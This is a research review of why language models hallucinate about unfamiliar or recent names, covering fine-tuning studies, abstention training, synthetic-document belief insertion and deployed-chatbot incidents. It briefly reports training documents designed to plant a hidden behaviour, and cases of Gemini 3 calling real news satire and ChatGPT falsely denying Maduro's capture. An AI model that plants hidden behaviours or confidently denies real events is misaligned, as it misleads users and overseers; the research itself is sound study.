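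In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of teaching a model facts it did not know through fine-tuning. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that the model hallucinates more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data increases.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, recreated the experiment. They prompted Qwen 2.5 1.5B in several ways and called a fact known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown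 facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduced the effect and cites studies that found it in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

In this research, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The experiments therefore measure damage to existing knowledge, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, and not how a model responds to an unfamiliar name like Veldrakis.

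In the newer work, Kaplan and colleagues also revise the explanation for the damage, concluding that new facts mostly interfere with old ones that have similar representations inside the model. They taught models invented facts about two kinds of names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the name was a random code such as "Loc_fcfb42", there was almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the damage came from a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge, it should have been similar for both kinds of names.

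This doesn't refute the blind-guess account, because a model could keep all its old facts and still learn to invent a birthplace for anyone it doesn't recognise.

Self-distillation was the best remedy in these experiments. The researchers trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's while it learned the new facts. This cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old knowledge, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

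### Losing the habit of abstaining

Rosen Zhelyazkov became prime minister of Bulgaria on 16 January 2025. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B, whose training data end earlier, what role he took on that date. The model replied that it couldn't find any information about a person of that name taking on a specific role that day, suggested that the information might not be public, and asked for more context. This is the right kind of reply for a new entity, since the model neither invented an office nor denied that he exists. (Zhelyazkov had held high office before, so his name may not be absent from the data.)

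Fine-tuning can destroy this behaviour even when the training data is unrelated to the question. Shen and colleagues asked the same model whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the original model said it was not aware of any such announcement. After they fine-tuned it on 400 questions and answers about contracts between invented companies, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." A version fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model, named Ringo Starr.

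Shen and colleagues attribute this to drift in the model's activations. In the original model, questions about well-known facts and questions about invented things produce clearly separate activations, but after fine-tuning on the contracts the two overlap. They also prove that the change in a model's tendency to abstain is at most a constant times the average movement of its final activations on questions it should decline. Abstention therefore can't collapse unless those activations move a long way. But large movements don't necessarily reduce abstention, so the proof doesn't establish that drift is the cause. The blind-guess account is a simpler explanation, since all 400 examples pair unfamiliar names with a confident answer.

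Their method, SEAT, has two parts. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, which limits drift. It also makes a copy of each training example in which a random made-up name replaces the subject, and penalises the model for responding to these copies differently from the original model:

loss = L_FT + γ · KL(p_base ‖ p_SEAT)

L_FT is the usual loss on the new facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the original's on the altered examples. The weight of this penalty is γ, set here to 1. If the original model declined to discuss a made-up company, the penalty trains the new model to keep declining.

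The main test has 187 questions about fictitious concepts. The table shows the share of replies that human judges accepted as admitting a lack of knowledge. In "replay", the researchers mixed examples of abstention into the training data.

| Model and new material | Ordinary fine-tuning | Replay | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, invented contracts | 0% | 80.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, invented authors | 0% | 48.7% | 97.7% |
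| Llama 3 8B, news from 2025 | 0% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, invented contracts | 0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, invented authors | 0% | 73.3% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news from 2025 | 0% | 78.0% | 100% |

The models learned the new material almost perfectly with all three methods. For Llama on the contracts, freezing weights alone kept abstention at 80.6%, and using the altered names alone kept it at 63.0%. Freezing adds no examples of abstention, so its success is evidence for drift. The benefit of the altered names fits the blind-guess account.

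Many of the test questions contain cues that the entity is invented, such as "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". SEAT models still abstained on 91% to 96% of questions about invented contracts and authors, which lack such cues, when the researchers had trained them on the other dataset. The models also answered 99.1% of well-known factual questions correctly, but questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* don't test whether the models are too cautious about obscure people.

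In the news rows, "news" refers to the training data, not the test questions. There is no abstention rate for events after the cutoff, only one question about the pope, which the SEAT model declined in almost the same words as the original model. The zeros are still a warning for anyone who wants to update a model by ordinary fine-tuning on recent news. The updated model may answer correctly about the ministers in that news but invent careers for all other ministers.

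### Reasoning and rewards

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this favours guessing if abstaining earns nothing, for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading does. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information, and often made up what was missing.

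Both reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning rather than directly from rewards. Tülu 3, a series of open models released after each stage of training, provides better evidence about rewards. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, then fell after the last, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Abstention increased when instructions listed situations in which not to answer, so the training had not completely removed the ability.

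The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and few of the questions resemble questions about names absent from the training data. In the closest set, questions count as unanswerable if their correct answers changed after the models' latest cutoff, but these questions can be about familiar people and places. More accurate models tended to abstain less on that set.

Training can instead reward a model for knowing how sure it should be. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have a model write ten answers to a question and mark each as "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If C is the group containing a given answer, the confidence reward for that answer is

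R = 1 if |C| ≥ 5 and the mark is "sure", or if |C| < 5 and the mark is "unsure"; otherwise R = 0.

Training needs a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

The next table covers three sets of questions not used in training. Unknown questions are those the original model got wrong. The abstention score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of unknown questions the model declined to answer with the share of its abstentions that were on unknown questions. The "prompted" column shows results for the original model when given only instructions to mark its confidence.

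| Model and questions | Abstention score, prompted | Abstention score, trained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 46.4 | 62.0 | 68.4% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 18.0 | 72.5 | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 17.9 | 53.3 | 65.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 51.7 | 79.1 | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 39.7 | 80.1 | 27.6% | 20.4% |
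| Qwen 2.5 7B, SciQ | 37.6 | 54.5 | 68.8% | 58.0% |

Abstention improved in every row, but accuracy fell by between almost nothing and 15 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from correct answers that the model now marks "unsure", which count as abstentions. Training that attached expressions of uncertainty to unknown questions, much as in the second TriviaQA experiment, reduced accuracy far more. When An and Xu tried one such method, R-Tuning, Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 26.3%.

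This test included neither invented nor new entities. If a model's guesses about Veldrakis agree only because the surname prompts the same guess each time, the confidence reward favours "sure". The correctness reward could counteract this only if the training data included such cases.

### Training on documents about things that do not exist

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example to see how it behaves in a situation that hasn't arisen. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have language models write thousands of articles and textbook passages that treat the falsehood as true, then train the model on them. Some of these falsehoods are about invented things, such as a "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" in economics. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) measured how this training affects a model's view of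 unrelated names.

They give the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Ondari River real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of two next words:

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

The test pairs each of 24 invented entities with a real one of the same kind, such as the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. For each entity, p(real) is averaged over three wordings and three system prompts. The separation is the average p(real) of the real entities minus that of the invented ones.

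| Version of Qwen3 8B | p(real), real entities | p(real), invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with each fact stated in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The separation fell from 0.938 to 0.620 entirely because the models became more likely to call invented entities real. The documents describe unfamiliar things with complete confidence, which likely taught the models to treat unfamiliar things as real in general. For famous fiction, p(real) rose much less, from 0.002 to 0.063, presumably because the models had already been trained on a lot of text about it.

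The last row is for a single model trained on documents about 1,025 facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. This model could learn to treat whatever is in the tag as true, instead of treating unfamiliar names as real everywhere. Its training also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, which may have helped as much as the tag did.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a similar measure and calls the loss of separation "reality drift". Its wordings and exact formula differ, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable. Installing false facts in Qwen3 14B reduced separation from 0.87 to 0.67. Training it instead on documents designed to give it a hidden behaviour reduced separation to 0.31. In the models trained on those documents, even Harry Potter's p(real) rose from 0.01 to 0.55, so the training did more than change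 the default answer for unfamiliar names.

Their remedy, grafting, starts from the version of the model that has been through pretraining only. They train that version on the documents, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add it to the finished assistant:

θ_graft = θ_assistant + Δ

Separation was 0.81 with the false facts and 0.70 with the hidden behaviours. A model trained on the documents first and then given assistant training showed almost no drift. In that order, the documents never directly alter what the assistant learned in post-training. The model's tendency to call unfamiliar names fictional may therefore come largely from assistant training.

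### "I don't know this" or "this does not exist"

Both studies treat high separation as a good sign, but the original Qwen3 8B scores high because it is almost certain that unfamiliar names are fictional. Neither test includes new entities. If the model treated the new minister the same way, it would give her a p(real) of about 0.01, which is a false denial. In the earlier hypothetical example, a calibrated reasoner would give any unrecognised name a p(real) of 0.70 one month after the cutoff. The drift to 0.343 is still not an improvement, because the models learned nothing from the documents about which unfamiliar names are real.

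| Training | Reply it encourages about an unfamiliar name | Suitable for the new minister? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions (Kang and colleagues) | "I don't know" | Yes |
| SEAT (Shen and colleagues) | Whatever the original model would have replied | Only if the original abstained |
| Confidence reward (An and Xu) | A guess marked "unsure", if the guesses vary | Yes, if the user sees the mark |
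| Facts in a tag (Sutradhar and Roger) or grafting | "Fictional", when the choice is between two words | No |

SEAT can preserve a model's admission that it has no information about a name, and also its claim that the name is fictional. Asked about a contract between two companies with random names, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, the original Llama model replied that it had no information, but added that they "appear to be fictional companies". That was correct, and the strange spelling was evidence for it. SEAT would also preserve the same remark about a real start-up with an odd name, where it would be false.

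The forced choice also hides how often a model would choose neither word. For most of the wordings in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, "real" and its alternative together typically had less than 5% of the probability. The researchers therefore also let the models reply freely and had another model label each reply as real, fictional or unknown (for example, "not a widely recognized entity"). After ordinary document training, 68% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies about made-up entities were labelled unknown, compared with 29% after grafting. The main analysis discards these replies, although many of them may be the only kind that would be right about both a made-up entity and a new one.

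## Cases from deployed systems

Besides the language model, a chat product has parts that most of these experiments leave out, such as a hidden prompt with today's date and a web search that may or may not run. Users' reports show how the whole system can fail on a recent event or a name missing from the training data. One documented reply is enough to prove that a failure occurs, but these reports can't be used to estimate how often, because people publish the strange replies and not the ordinary ones.

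### A disease that researchers planted online

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and her colleagues invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who spend too long in front of screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she wanted to show students how a language model can come to treat a loose mention on the web as an established disease.

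The team left plenty of clues that the paper was fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university is in a city that doesn't exist. The team also wrote in the methods section that the paper is made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. A model that has never been exposed to the word can still call it a rare condition if a user asks about it, as models did with the invented medical terms in PhantomBench. But no model would guess the name from a description of sore eyes, so the planted text must have somehow reached any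 chatbot that supplied it unprompted.

A model could have picked up the invented disease bixonimania through training or through a live search. Osmanovic Thunström stresses training, because much of the text that developers use comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the April replies, a search seems more likely, because the pages were only weeks or months old and developers usually stop collecting text well before they release a model. *Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, cannot have been a source for those replies, because it appeared on the preprint server later, on 6 May.

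Before 2024, bixonimania was an invented entity absent from the web and from every model. Once the pages were up, a search could find it, though it was probably still absent from the models' weights. Later models may have learned it in training. Osmanovic Thunström says a peer-reviewed journal article then cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she thinks made models even more likely to treat it as real. Now that the hoax is famous, bixonimania is closer to a well-known fictional entity like Sherlock Holmes, and a model with accurate information about it can identify who made it up.

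Neither account includes a test from before the name was planted, so nobody can tell how the same chatbots would have answered while it was still absent. The later replies are evidence of poor filtering more than of overconfidence about unknown names. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

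The abstract of *Bixonimania* calls the disease "recently identified" and describes a trial with 50 participants. A careful model that didn't recognise the name might have inferred that the disease could be newer than its training data, and the abstract's wording supports that inference.

### Models that disputed the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its public release. In a post quoted by Van Adrichem and colleagues, he wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*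 also reports that a Google search ended the dispute.

Some suspicion is reasonable, since users do make up dates and evidence, and an offline model can't check them. But 2024 was a poor guess, because models are usually released months after their training data end and are often used for a year or more after that. A model with data through 2024 should have expected the year to be 2025 or later.

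In September 2025, the developer Simon Willison reported a different mistake. He asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, for key world events of December 2024, and it replied that this date was in the future. The model's documented training cutoff was June 2025, so missing training data can't explain the mistake unless the documentation was wrong.

A model can mistake a new entity for a fictional one even when the prompt gives the current date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google displays in lightly summarised form, the model treated this date as being in the future, the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an unreal model. One plausible cause is that nearly everything in its training data about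 late 2025 was a forecast or a story.

Three months later the problem persisted even with search switched on. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the Department of War, a name the US defence department adopted in September 2025. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its displayed reasoning had described the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were at the frontier, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 speculative, though both were real products. In another conversation it treated the date in its prompt as further evidence that the search results were simulated.

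According to jefftk, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway. A test that graded only its answers would have found no false denial. The displayed reasoning is a summary and may not match the computation behind the answer, but it suggests that the model used the search results to answer without treating them as true.

### A president's capture

Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and suggested misinformation was to blame. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED consulted, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, so usable reports were already online.

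Maduro's name was in every model's training data, so this is a false denial of an event rather than of an entity. Both services could search the web, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that ChatGPT probably did not. Its model had a cutoff of September 2024, and when CJR's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it ran a search and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR concludes that the fault lay in the automatic decision about when to search. Products don't search for every question because searching takes time and costs money.

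Marcus assumes that OpenAI had patched the error, which was gone when he ran his own brief tests a couple of hours after WIRED's. The retest on 5 January doesn't show whether OpenAI patched the error or the model was inconsistent in deciding when to search. Either way, the model's weights probably hadn't changed when its answer reversed.

Perplexity's reply is harder to explain by a missing search alone. It gave Maduro's status "as of late 2025", so it had drawn on fairly recent information, possibly pages published just before the capture. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore spent less computation on the answer. CJR considers the reply technically accurate because it specified late 2025. That seems generous, because the reply also said, without giving a date, that no such invasion had happened.

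The question may have been risky because Maduro is famous. An unfamiliar name at least hints that a search is needed, whereas a question about a well-known president looks answerable from the training data. CJR lists this kind of misjudgement among the ways the decision whether to search can go wrong.

In April 2026, the personal blog In That Howling Infinite published *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a long argument with ChatGPT about the capture. There is no record of whether search was on, so the post adds little evidence about the cause, but it suggests that any patch was incomplete.

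### Screening papers for invented references

Conference organisers also need to know whether cited works exist, and they have thousands of references to check. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 53 (1.1%) with fabricated citations that had passed peer review. ICLR 2026, another conference, then ran an automated reference checker on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without review. Its organisers acknowledged that the checker had a significant false-positive rate.

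This account does not attribute ICLR's false positives to recent papers, and they may have had other causes, such as abbreviated titles or gaps in a database. The rate may also depend partly on how a hallucinated citation is defined. Kim and colleagues point out that venues have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as one.

Even a very good checker would raise many false alarms on the NeurIPS papers. Suppose each paper had 50 references, and each of the 53 faulty papers had five fabricated ones. Then 265 of about 242,000 references would be fabricated, or roughly one in 900, far below the 2% that Kim and colleagues assumed. A checker that caught every fabrication and wrongly flagged only 1% of the genuine references would raise about 2,400 false alarms, or about nine for each fabrication caught. The true share of fabrications may be higher, because the audit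 may have missed some.

Published papers also reveal little about the models that produced their fabricated references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes this limitation in an earlier audit by the same researchers, which flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in open-access biomedical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Such an audit can't show which model fabricated a reference, how often that model fabricates them, or how often it declined to supply one, since refusals don't appear in bibliographies. The researchers therefore prompted 26 models directly.

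### What live search changes

Searching for an unrecognised name gives further evidence about whether it is invented or new. The search result multiplies the odds of invented to new by P(result | invented) / P(result | new), where the result is either a hit, meaning a page that describes the thing as real, or nothing. The next table starts from odds of 3 to 1 and uses hypothetical hit rates.

| Situation | Chance of a hit if invented | Chance of a hit if new | Odds of invented to new after a hit | Odds of invented to new after no hit |
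|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister, whom the national press covers | 5% | 98% | 0.15 to 1 | 143 to 1 |
| A small new firm, with thin coverage | 5% | 40% | 0.38 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| A name for which someone has planted pages | 90% | 98% | 2.8 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

Search can help a model tell whether the minister is real or invented, which it could not do from memory. If the search finds her, the model can avoid wrongly denying that she exists. If it finds nothing, she is very likely invented, and the model has strong reason not to describe her.

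Thin search coverage mainly weakens the evidence from an empty result. If searches find no trace of six in ten new firms, finding nothing barely changes the odds that a firm exists, and "I can't find this firm" is a much better reply than "There is no such firm". Models with search tools don't reliably make that distinction and have flagged references after one failed lookup. Kim and colleagues got better results when their program bibtex-updater searched first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged only the references the program left undecided. Together they caught 99.0% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real papers, though this result is again an upper bound.

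Planted pages instead weaken the evidence from a hit. In the last row, a hit barely changes the odds. Several hits may be no better than one if they share a source. The blog posts and preprints about bixonimania came from one team, and the journal article relied on a preprint. A hit can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. Many of the fabricated biomedical references carried an identifier that leads to a real but unrelated paper, so a checker that tests only whether the identifier works would pass them.

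The same search can also give a different result later. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026 as fabricated, and a search now finds reports of the hoax. A model whose training data end in 2025 may have learned about the disease from the planted pages, but its data would not include the withdrawal, so a search would correct what it had learned.
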